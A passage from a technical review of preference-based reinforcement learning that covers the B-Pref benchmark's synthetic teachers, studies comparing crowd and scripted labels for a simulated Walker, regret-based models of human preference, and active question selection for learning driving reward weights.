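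Each experiment has a fixed label budget. PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms compared, gets 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds per question. At that rate, a person would need about half an hour to give 500 labels and 17 to 28 hours to give 20,000. Labeling for the arm tasks would therefore take far more patience than most robot users have.

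For the walking tasks, *B-Pref* reports the normalised return, which is the return of a policy trained from preferences divided by the return of one trained directly on the benchmark reward. Returns of 720 and 900, for example, give a score of 0.8. Scores above 1 are possible, as in the 2017 experiments. For the arm tasks, *B-Pref* reports how often the arm succeeds.

Results also vary a lot between runs of the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see how much the conclusions would change. The median score across games was so unstable that a reliable comparison took 50 to 100 runs, while most papers used three to ten. Using the mean instead can let a few extreme scores dominate the result.

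They recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The ordinary mean is 0.70, and the interquartile mean is 0.85. The interquartile mean better represents a typical run, but it doesn't show the two failures, which matter to anyone who has to rely on the robot. *B-Pref* uses the interquartile mean over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals, and gives the ordinary mean and the median in its supplement.

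### PrefPPO and PEBBLE

The benchmark compares two algorithms. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with proximal policy optimisation in place of TRPO, so it still learns only from fresh runs. PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, adds a period of exploration before the first question and keeps all past experience for reuse.

To give the teacher something better to compare than an untrained robot's flailing, PEBBLE first trains the robot on a reward for novelty:

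$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where s^(k) is the k-th nearest of the states that the robot has already visited. A state at a distance of 0.1 from that neighbour earns −2.3, while a state at a distance of 1 earns 0. The robot therefore seeks out postures and movements unlike its earlier ones. This phase uses no labels, and the first clips that the teacher sees are more varied.

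PEBBLE then trains the policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores every step in memory and learns from it many times. Each time the reward network changes, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step, so a step that earned 0.2 early on might earn 0.7 after the next batch of labels. This takes computer time but no new labels from the teacher.

To make the comparison fair, *B-Pref* gave both algorithms the exploration phase and the method of choosing questions by disagreement between reward networks. So any remaining advantage of PEBBLE probably comes mainly from reusing experience.

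### What the benchmark found

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, with especially large gains on the arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose labels are always correct, but often did badly with the noisy and Mistake teachers. An error rate of 10% was thus enough to seriously hurt PEBBLE, the best algorithm of the time.

*B-Pref* also tried label smoothing on the Walker with the Mistake teacher, replacing labels of 1 with 0.95 and labels of 0 with 0.05 to keep the network from becoming fully confident. The gains were marginal. The paper attributes this method to Christiano and colleagues, but their allowance for random answers changes the predicted probability instead of the label. With their allowance, a wrong label that contradicts a confident network has almost no effect, whereas a smoothed wrong label still pulls the two predicted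 returns together with about 95% of the force of an unsmoothed one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the original allowance would have helped.

On the Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the oracle. The Equal teacher probably did better because the oracle's labels train the network to score even two nearly identical clips differently, while a tie keeps their scores close.

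The benchmark also used PEBBLE on the Quadruped to compare ways of choosing questions. The best results came from pairs on which the reward networks disagreed, or on which a single network's prediction was close to 50:50. Choosing pairs to cover as many different behaviours as possible was slower and no better than choosing at random. With the Equal teacher, the uncertain pairs produced more ties than random pairs did, but the policy still ended up better. These results support disagreement-based questions more strongly than the 2017 experiments did, but they come from one task, on the same robot where Lee and colleagues had already found a benefit.

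Neither a declining schedule, which starts with twice as many questions and asks fewer later, nor an increasing one, which starts with half as many and asks more later, brought a large gain over asking the same number in every session. The declining schedule used in the 2017 experiments therefore seems to matter less than continuing to label during training.

All these results are somewhat optimistic because the experimenters tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each task, using the benchmark reward to compare them. Someone who teaches a robot a task with an unknown reward has no such score for choosing settings.

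### Are the errors themselves invented?

*B-Pref* criticises the oracle as unrealistic, but its own error rate of 10% and memory factor of 0.9 are not estimated from recorded human choices either, so its five teachers are arguably invented too. *B-Pref* concedes that each flaw alone may not match real human behaviour, but argues that changing one setting at a time isolates the effect of each flaw, and that other researchers can easily combine the settings into more complex teachers.

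This is a good defence of B-Pref as a stress test, because an algorithm that breaks down when one label in ten is wrong will probably struggle with people too. It is less convincing as a reason to use B-Pref to predict how well an algorithm will learn from people, since an algorithm might handle all six teachers and still fail with people who err in some other way. Combining the settings wouldn't entirely solve this problem. Every teacher the program can produce judges a clip by some sum of its rewards, not by regret, which Knox and colleagues found to predict human choices better.

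*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test with people, in which results with synthetic labels predicted which method would come first with human labels but not how well the robot would do. The PAWS method updates the policy on whole segments instead of single steps, and its synthetic teacher ranks segments by how likely an expert policy would be to take the same actions. For two robot-arm tasks, ten people also labelled 50 pairs each. All eight methods compared did worse with human labels than with 50 synthetic labels on Button Press, but better on Door Open. A version of PAWS came first on both tasks with either kind of label, although its lead with human labels on Button Press (57% success against 55%) was well within the margin of error.

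### Errors that depend on what the clips show

People presumably make more mistakes on some pairs of clips than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that B-Pref's teachers are too simple in this respect. For example, when two clips are nearly alike, B-Pref's Equal teacher labels them a tie, while an inexperienced person may guess.

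They kept the share of wrong labels fixed and changed which pairs received them. The learner was RIME, an algorithm designed to cope with wrong labels. It treats labels that strongly contradict the reward network's predictions as suspect and reverses the most suspect ones. The returns below, out of a possible 1,000, are averages over five runs.

| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 40% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
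|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Clips that resemble each other | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| Pairs to which the network gives similar returns | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
| A mixture of the last two criteria | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |

On Cheetah with a 40% error rate, the robot learned something from labels with random errors but nothing when the errors fell on pairs that the network couldn't separate. RIME's filter removes labels that contradict the network's predictions, and a wrong label on such a pair doesn't contradict them. The network therefore trains on the wrong label, and its later predictions agree with the mistake.

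The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On the Walker at a 10% error rate, the same kind of error did less damage than random errors. Li and colleagues report that at this rate, errors tied to the behaviour were harder to handle than random ones in 83% of comparisons. This count overstates the strength of the evidence because it includes differences as small as 568 against 575, with standard deviations of 168 and 270. Despite its label filter, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on the Cheetah against PEBBLE and two other algorithms that don't filter labels.

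Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers. On a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the smallest model gave the wrong answer for 46% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The learner still reached a return of −201, where 0 is perfect, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike, so they did little harm. Two larger models erred on 7% and 1% of pairs, and their mistakes did more harm than random errors, though each of these results comes from a single run. On a harder task with a robot arm and a football, no model was good enough to teach the robot.

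A teacher's error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage its mistakes will do. Two teachers who are both wrong on 10% of pairs can train robots that behave quite differently.

### When labellers disagree with each other

B-Pref simulates one teacher at a time and defines the teacher's errors as departures from a single benchmark reward. In large sets of human labels, people may also disagree about what makes behavior good, since one person may care about speed and another about smooth movement. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward network designed for such disagreement, using labels from 100 people for simulated walking and maze tasks and from ten people for robot-arm tasks.

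PrefMoE contains four smaller networks, called experts, that each compute a reward, and a router that weights each expert based on the whole clip. On six walking tasks, the resulting policies scored 84.3 on average, where 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert policy. The same design with only one expert scored 77.4, and a version of RIME scored 67.3. On the arm tasks, the average success rate was 74.6% with four experts and 73.4% with one, a difference too small to tell which is better.

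The experimenters then reversed a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the human labels. With 30% reversed, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, or about 74 points, while the single-expert design fell to 57.0 and RIME to 59.8. RIME lost the fewest points as errors increased, but it started from a much lower score.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to different experts learning different people's criteria, but the evidence for this is indirect. Four experts have more adjustable parameters than one, which might help for other reasons. Better evidence is that the advantage was negligible with labels from ten people and large with the same total number of labels from 100 people. However, the router's input is only the clip, not the labeller's identity, so PrefMoE still gives one answer when two people disagree about the same pair. It can apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour,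 but it can't learn a separate reward for each person.

### Two methods tested with more reliable teachers

Other work from 2026 aims to learn faster from a synthetic teacher and does not address wrong labels. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that always agree with the benchmark reward. The robot learns to predict both the reward and the consequences of its actions. Before each step, it uses these predictions to compare many possible sequences of actions, then carries out the first action of the most promising one. A sequence gets extra credit if the robot's prediction networks disagree about it, so the robot tries actions it can still learn from. Once the label budget runs out, the robot stops planning and uses an ordinary policy.

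On ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1%, against 60.8% to 62.6% for three alternatives. These rates are averages over all of training, so they favour methods that learn quickly. The strongest alternative was the same planner without a bonus for uncertainty.

UBP2 favours questions about pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty about the reward. Without this rule, the average fell a good deal, to 69.3%, but removing the bonus for reward uncertainty during planning hardly mattered (75.5%). These results refine B-Pref's finding on disagreement, since questions seem to be more useful when they also concern behaviour that might be good. Nabail and colleagues didn't test whether this holds when the teacher errs. They also tuned how far ahead the robot plans separately for each task, which again requires a known measure of success.

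*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses no learned reward. For each pair of segments, its synthetic teacher casts 50 votes, with errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. If 37 of the 50 votes favour the first segment, the estimated probability of preferring it is 0.74, and inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a difference in return of log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to this difference.

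The teacher also adds the rewards that the robot collected after the segment, in the rest of the run, so it prefers a robot moving toward its goal to one moving away. The theory behind SP3O allows for a person who estimates these later rewards with some error, but in the robot experiments the teacher takes them from the recorded run.

On long runs with the simulated Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, SP3O did better than three other methods that don't learn a reward, for at least one choice of segment length. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a great many labels throughout training. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, their set-up implies 2,250 pairs per update and about 11 million votes over the 100 updates. The 2017 robots could be trained with 700 labels because a learned reward can score new behaviour without asking the teacher again.

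## Fifty people per comparison: do synthetic labels predict human ones?

Testing how well a synthetic teacher stands in for a person requires synthetic and human labels for the same robot and task. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected both in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, with 2,033 people from 46 countries giving about 280,000 answers.

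The robot was the two-legged Walker from the DeepMind Control Suite, and the tasks were to stand, walk and run. For each task, one policy learned directly from the benchmark reward, one from the labels of an oracle teacher and one from the labels of the crowd. The last two used PEBBLE, with the addition that the reward network also learned how the robot's state changes from step to step. Training went as follows:

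1. The robot moves at random for 1,000 steps, then explores for 9,000 steps without any labels.
2. The program picks 200 pairs of clips on which the reward networks disagree. Fifty people judge each pair, and each answers with one of the clips, a tie or "cannot tell".
3. The majority answer becomes the label. Pairs with a majority of "cannot tell" drop out, at most 27 in any round.
4. The reward networks train on 100 of the remaining labels, and the policy trains on the new reward for 20,000 steps.

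Steps 2 to 4 make up one round. There were ten rounds, the last at training step 190,000, so each learned reward is based on 1,000 labels. The policy then kept training on the final reward until step 500,000. Metcalf and colleagues drew ten different random sets of 100 labels in each round and averaged their results over ten seeds.

### Before and after the last round

The scores below are normalised returns averaged over the period given, so a robot that learns slowly scores lower over the whole run even if it performs well by the end.

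| Period | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During labelling (to step 190,000) | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After labelling (to step 500,000) | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | Crowd | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Crowd and oracle labels were about equally useful while labelling continued. A gap opened after labelling stopped, and it was by far the largest for standing, the easiest of the three tasks. The timing suggests that the problem is partly in how the learned reward generalises. For 310,000 steps the policies moved into unlabelled behaviour, where the reward fitted to the crowd's labels was a worse guide than the one fitted to the oracle's.

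The first round gave the opposite result. No policy had yet learned from any labels, so the crowd and the oracle judged identical clips for all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward on each set of labels, then trained a policy on each reward for 20,000 steps.

| First round only | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised return, crowd labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Normalised return, oracle labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
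| Pairs where crowd and oracle gave the same label | 71% | 75% | 58% |

The crowd's labels did better on every task, although only slightly for running. The running score of 1.01 is also less impressive than it looks, because even the policy trained on the benchmark reward can presumably hardly run at this stage. The lead did not last, and it disappears when the scores are averaged over the ten rounds.

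The 58% match on running seems low for labels that worked so well. This is partly because the oracle never declared a tie in this round, so every tie in the crowd's labels counts as a mismatch. If 20% of the crowd's labels were ties, for example, a 58% match overall would mean a 72.5% match on the rest. A study of acrobatic drone flight found a similar 60.7% agreement between people and a hand-written reward.

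### Why people help most at the start

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to these ties. An untrained Walker mostly twitches on the ground, and in many pairs neither clip is a better example of walking. A person can call such a pair a tie, but the oracle has to pick a winner even if the returns differ by a hundredth of a point. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the *B-Pref* result that a teacher who declares ties taught the Quadruped better than the oracle did. But nobody tested it by giving the synthetic teacher in this experiment a tie option to see whether the crowd's lead disappears.

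Later in training, the clips show two robots that both more or less perform the task, and people find it harder to tell which is better. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *S-EPOA* by sorting pairs according to the gap between their returns and labelling 60 pairs for each gap. The smaller the gap, the less often the human label matched the benchmark reward. They labelled the pairs themselves and knew the tasks well, so unfamiliarity with the robots is unlikely to explain the decline.

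The usual method of choosing questions, which selects pairs that the reward networks disagree about, makes this worse. Suppose two networks misjudge the difference between two returns by 1, in opposite directions. If the true difference is 0, they give the first clip a 27% and a 73% chance of winning. If the true difference is 5, they give it 98% and nearly 100%. The method therefore favours pairs with nearly equal returns, as Mu and colleagues prove for networks whose errors are equally large on every clip. Real networks probably make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, which would weaken the effect. Mu and colleagues' method first teaches the robot a range of distinct skills, then favours questions that compare clips from skills with different expected returns. It did better than PEBBLE and three later methods in most tests with a synthetic teacher that guesses when returns are close.

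In interviews for *FARPLS* (2024), a labelling system for robot trajectories, some participants said they were bored and mentally exhausted after comparing many similar runs of one simple task. Others did not know at first what to look for, or pointed out that a video does not show contact force.

Similarity doesn't fully explain the late gap in the Walker experiment, however. If people had found the last clips hard to judge, they should have disagreed with each other more, but they disagreed less. On standing, where the crowd's labels hurt the robot's performance most, annotators agreed strongly on most late pairs, yet over the ten rounds standing had the lowest match between crowd and oracle. Confusion is unlikely to produce both results. It seems more likely that the crowd shared an idea of good standing that differed from the benchmark reward's.

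### Agreement between annotators

The measure of agreement here is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators give the same answer to a question, and P_e is the chance that they would do so if everyone answered at random with the same overall mix of answers. If P_e is 40%, a kappa of 0.1 means that two annotators agree on 46% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.45 means that they agree on 67%. Across the three tasks, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. So the crowd's labels did better than the oracle's when the annotators hardly agreed with each other, and worse when agreement was moderate.

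It is tempting to clean crowd labels by keeping only the pairs on which people agree. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the labels from the first round:

| Crowd labels used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 pairs with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Low agreement was clearly bad, but high agreement was no better than a random choice, and on walking it was much worse. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest and lowest groups share 27 pairs, which reduces the contrast between them.

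Metcalf and colleagues don't explain the result, but a likely reason is that people agree on the obvious pairs. A hundred obvious pairs repeat the same coarse distinction and don't show the network how to rank other behaviour. A split vote is also informative because it suggests that two clips are about equally good. The majority rule discards most of this information, since a vote of 26 to 24 produces the same label as a vote of 50 to 0. The synthetic teacher of Assmus and colleagues also casts 50 votes per pair, but their algorithm learns from the share of votes. Metcalf and colleagues had the vote shares for their own pairs and could have trained on them.

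### A walk that was a run

The same benchmark reward generated the oracle's labels and scored all the policies, so the oracle's labels can't be wrong by that measure, and any difference between the crowd's standard and the benchmark's counts as an error by the crowd. If people prefer a relaxed stance that the reward penalizes, a policy that learns this preference perfectly will still get a low score.

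The walking task shows that the reward, the instructions and the word "walk" can be only loosely connected. Metcalf and colleagues took their walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, whose guide for the Walker covers movement to the right and body height but not gait. The robot trained to walk from the crowd's labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once. It is hard to tell whether the robot that was supposed to run ever had both feet off the ground, so the two behaviours may have been swapped.

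The benchmark reward would not reveal this mistake. In the DeepMind Control Suite's code, the walking reward rises until an upright robot reaches 1 metre per second and then stays level, so a slow run can earn the maximum reward. Metcalf and colleagues show the gait only for the policies trained on crowd labels, and the policies trained on oracle labels may well have run too. Someone who wanted a walking robot might have been unhappy with both.

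The late gap is good evidence that crowd labels reproduce the benchmark reward less well than oracle labels do, which researchers need to know before reporting a benchmark score from synthetic labels alone. But it is only weak evidence that the crowd taught the robot badly. Testing that would require a new group of people to compare the finished policies without knowing which labels had trained them, and the experiment didn't include this comparison.

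The experiment also used only one learning algorithm. Researchers mostly use synthetic labels to decide which of several algorithms is better, and testing one algorithm with synthetic and human labels can't show whether both kinds of label would produce the same ranking. The conclusion that synthetic labels are suitable for developing new methods therefore goes somewhat beyond the data.

In other comparisons, too, using human labels instead of synthetic ones usually lowered performance only modestly, by an amount that depended on the task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with people over seven sets of recorded robot data. Nearly all of the drop came from two sets with a walking robot, and the score on one of them fell from 108.1 to 90.8. In *MENTOR*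 (2024), human and synthetic labels differed on 10% to 20% of pairs, and the robots learned at similar speeds on the two tasks tested. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected crowd labels for 30 tasks and filtered out unreliable answers. Policies trained on the remaining labels were competitive with policies trained on hand-designed rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), however, uses only oracle labels in its main experiments and reports that crowdsourced labels were harder to learn from, perhaps because annotators had different preferences.

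### Regret instead of summed reward

All these comparisons count a human label as an error if it favours the clip with the lower return. That is fair only if people are trying to judge total reward. In a study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's return above the video, as a tiebreaker for close pairs. For some pairs, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower return because the higher-return clip looked clumsy or indirect.

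Regret, the alternative from Knox and colleagues, adds up how far each decision in a clip falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

V*(s) is the average return that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the average return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the best policy. Each term is zero if the robot chose a best action and positive otherwise. The probability of a preference has the same form as in the Bradley-Terry model, with regret in place of return and the sign reversed:

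$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

If actions have no random effects, the sum simplifies to V*(start) − [G + V*(end)], where G is the return of the clip. Regret therefore depends on where the robot starts and ends, as well as on the rewards in between.

A small example based on the delivery game of Knox and colleagues shows how the two models can give different results. A van is five moves from its destination, and reaching it gives a reward of 50. Every other move gives a reward of −1, except that a move onto a square with a coin gives 0. The coins stay in place. In one clip, the van makes two moves toward the destination on plain road, and in the other, it makes two moves directly away from it, over two squares with coins.

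| Clip | Return | Best possible return from the start | Best possible return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the destination | −2 | 46 | 48 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |
| Away, over coins | 0 | 46 | 45 | 46 − (0 + 45) = 1 |

A person prefers the detour with probability 0.88 under the summed-reward model, but prefers the direct route with probability 0.73 under the regret model.

Regret-based labels also distinguish good decisions from good luck. In the earlier example of tossing a cup onto a shelf, a teacher who judges by regret and never errs ranks both tosses equally, whether the cup lands or smashes. Both rank above the gentle placement if a successful toss earns 11, and below it if a successful toss earns 9. These labels reveal the best action, whereas outcome-based labels could do so only if the teacher sometimes erred. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based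 labels on all possible pairs always determine the set of best policies, even in tasks where runs vary in length.

### The evidence from people

To test whether people judge this way, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The subjects learned the rules of the delivery game, whose rewards were expressed in dollars, and played it themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips on a ten-by-ten grid. After removing people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

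The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of 0.57 to the answer people chose, and summed reward assigned it 0.54. Regret therefore describes the preferences better, but both models leave much of what people did unexplained. In a more direct test, which compared pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. Summed reward cannot explain this preference.

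The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 labels per set, rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than those learned with the summed-reward model, but with about 180 or more, both models always did. If anything, the comparison favored summed reward, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help that model. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random ones.

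Regret is harder to use on a robot. V* depends on the reward, so in principle the program has to solve the task again every time it adjusts the learned reward. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a fixed set of policies and recording how often each would meet a coin, a sheep or a brick road from every square. The program could then quickly estimate which of these policies was best for any candidate reward. This works on a grid of a hundred squares with a handful of features, but it is hard to extend to a robot with many joints and a reward computed by a neural network.

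The model also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which may be unrealistic for an unfamiliar robot. Assmus and colleagues object to this assumption and propose a model that also counts the rewards that follow a clip. Their model requires a person to understand the robot's current behaviour but not the ideal one.

### Changing the way people judge

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a team that included four of the researchers behind the regret model, tests whether instructions and training can move people toward one model or the other. All subjects learned the true reward first, so the interventions changed how they turned it into preferences.

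Showing people each clip's return or regret, without telling them to use it, moved their answers significantly toward the displayed quantity. Each group had about 40 people. This casts some doubt on studies that show returns to their labellers, including the one for *Residual Reward Models*, because their labels are partly synthetic.

Training people to calculate either regret or summed reward also worked, with ten people per group. When the trained subjects played a new spaceship game, only the summed-reward training still had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. In the new game, untrained subjects already followed the regret model more closely than the trained subjects followed the summed-reward model. This supports the original finding with new people and a new reward, although both games are simple grids and the two studies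 share some researchers.

Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly but significantly toward summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging that. With only nine people per group, small effects would be easy to miss.

This bears on the Walker experiment. The 2017 guide told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and the instructions of Metcalf and colleagues also limited people to the behaviour in the video. Both resemble the question about immediate outcomes, so they may have pushed the crowd toward the oracle's way of judging. With a neutral question, the match between crowd and oracle might have been lower than 58% to 75%. A Walker that lurches forward quickly and is about to fall can have a higher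 return than one getting up from the ground, but a person free to consider what happens next could easily prefer the second. Metcalf and colleagues did not fit a regret model to their labels, so it is unknown how many of the mismatches have this cause.

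## Known ingredients, unknown weights: asking a robot's user the most informative questions

The reward networks in the Walker experiment had to learn from 1,000 labels both what matters in a walk and how much each thing matters. Designers can often specify what matters. For a delivery robot, they might list speed, distance from people and effort without knowing how a particular user would trade one against another. The true reward is then partly known, and only a few weights are missing. Because there are so few, a program can keep track of which values are still plausible and choose each question to narrow them down.

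In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) did this for simulated driving. Demonstrations are a poor guide for driving because people can only show how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. According to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), studies of automated driving suggest that people prefer a car that drives more timidly than they do.

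### A reward with five unknown numbers

Each ingredient is a feature, a number that the program can compute from recorded behaviour. The driving task has five: closeness to the edge of the road, keeping to a lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)$$

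Here Φ_i(ξ) is the total of feature i over the trajectory and w_i is its weight. The designer writes the features, and the user's answers determine the weights. The reward is linear in the features, but the features can be complicated. The collision feature, for example, is a bell-shaped function of the distance between the cars, stretched along the direction in which the other car is heading. The designer has therefore specified much of the true reward before the user answers the first question.

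Each question shows two trajectories of the user's car in the same scenario, with the same starting positions and the other car moving the same way. The program also generates the scenario, so the questions can cover dilemmas that rarely occur in recorded traffic.

### What one answer reveals

The program keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible weight vector. At first, all vectors of length 1 or less are equally likely. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each vector by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer:

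$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto p(w)\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-I\,w\cdot\varphi}}, \qquad \varphi = \Phi(A)-\Phi(B)$$

where I is +1 if the user prefers A and −1 if the user prefers B. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

Suppose there are only two features, speed and clearance from the other car. In trajectory A, the car passes fast and close, with features (3, 1). In trajectory B, it passes slowly and leaves more room, with features (1, 3). The difference φ is (2, −2). Three candidate weight vectors are equally likely, and the user picks B.

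| Candidate user | Weights (speed, clearance) | w · φ | Chance of picking B | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Balanced | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cautious | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

One answer nearly rules out the hurried user, but the balanced user is still quite plausible. With five features and a continuous range of weights, the program can't list every candidate, so it randomly samples some from its belief.

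### Choosing the next question

Sadigh and colleagues choose questions by volume removal. The volume is the total probability left after the multiplication, before the program rescales it to 1. An answer of B removes the average probability that the candidates had given to A, and vice versa. Since the user's answer isn't known in advance, the program looks for the pair whose less useful answer still removes as much as possible:

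$$\max_{\varphi}\ \min\big\{\,E[1-P(A \succ B \mid w)],\ \ E[1-P(B \succ A \mid w)]\,\big\}$$

The two quantities add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 0.5. A pair reaches it whenever both answers are equally likely under the belief.

If A and B are identical, every candidate user would choose at random, so this rule gives the pair the maximum score even though the answer reveals nothing. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a thesis that includes the driving work, describes a way to speed up the sampling that also avoids this problem. The program replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with min(1, e^{I w·φ}), which lowers the probability only of candidates that disagree with the answer, so an identical pair removes nothing.

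Volume removal was still a popular approach when *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed information gain as a replacement:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - E_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is large when the program can't predict the answer, and the second is small when each candidate user would be sure of their own answer. The best questions therefore divide the candidates into groups that would confidently give different answers.

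The following table applies the rules to three questions, with the three candidates equally likely.

| Question | Volume removed, Bradley-Terry | Volume removed, shortcut | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| The pair above, φ = (2, −2) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.32 bits |
| A pair with twice the contrast, φ = (4, −4) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 bits |

The pair with more contrast is also easier for people to judge, since the hurried and cautious users would each give their expected answer 98% of the time instead of 88%. Choosing questions by disagreement between reward networks tends to select pairs with nearly equal returns, and this addresses that weakness.

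Both rules choose each question without planning later ones. Sadigh proves that the volume removal rule, given three times as many questions as the best possible plan, still removes at least 95% of the volume that plan would remove. The proof doesn't account for errors from sampling or from the search for the best pair, which can get stuck on a mediocre one.

### Checking the method with hidden weights

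In simulation, a synthetic teacher answers according to a hidden weight vector. Sadigh and colleagues then measure the alignment between the belief and the hidden weights:

$$m = E\left[\frac{w \cdot w_{\text{true}}}{|w|\,|w_{\text{true}}|}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The average starts at 0 because every direction is equally likely at first. In the small example, if the user is the cautious one, the three candidates have alignments of 0, 0.71 and 1. The single answer raises the average alignment from 0.57 to 0.82.

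Sadigh and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first drew two weight vectors at random from the current belief, computed the best trajectory for each and showed the user both trajectories. The second chose the best question from a fixed set of sampled questions instead of constructing new ones. The full method came closer to the hidden weights than either, with paired t-statistics of 122.4 and 35.4 (p < 0.0001 for both). After 200 questions, the belief was concentrated near the true values of the five weights.

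These statistics show that the advantage was consistent, but not how large it was. They are also based on 2,000 paired measurements, many of which probably come from successive questions in the same runs. If so, the measurements aren't independent, and the statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is.

A further test let the program choose any difference in features, without having to find two drivable trajectories that produce it. Choosing questions actively still helped, but constructing new questions was no better than searching a fixed set. Constructing questions therefore seems to help because the space of real trajectories is too large for a fixed set to cover well.

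Alignment is a convenient measure, but it compares reward weights rather than how the car drives. If a feature barely varies between trajectories, its weight can be badly wrong without affecting the car's behaviour, while a small error in the weight on collisions might matter a lot. Alignment also depends on units, so the same two reward functions will have a different score if a designer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second.

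### Ten questions for real users

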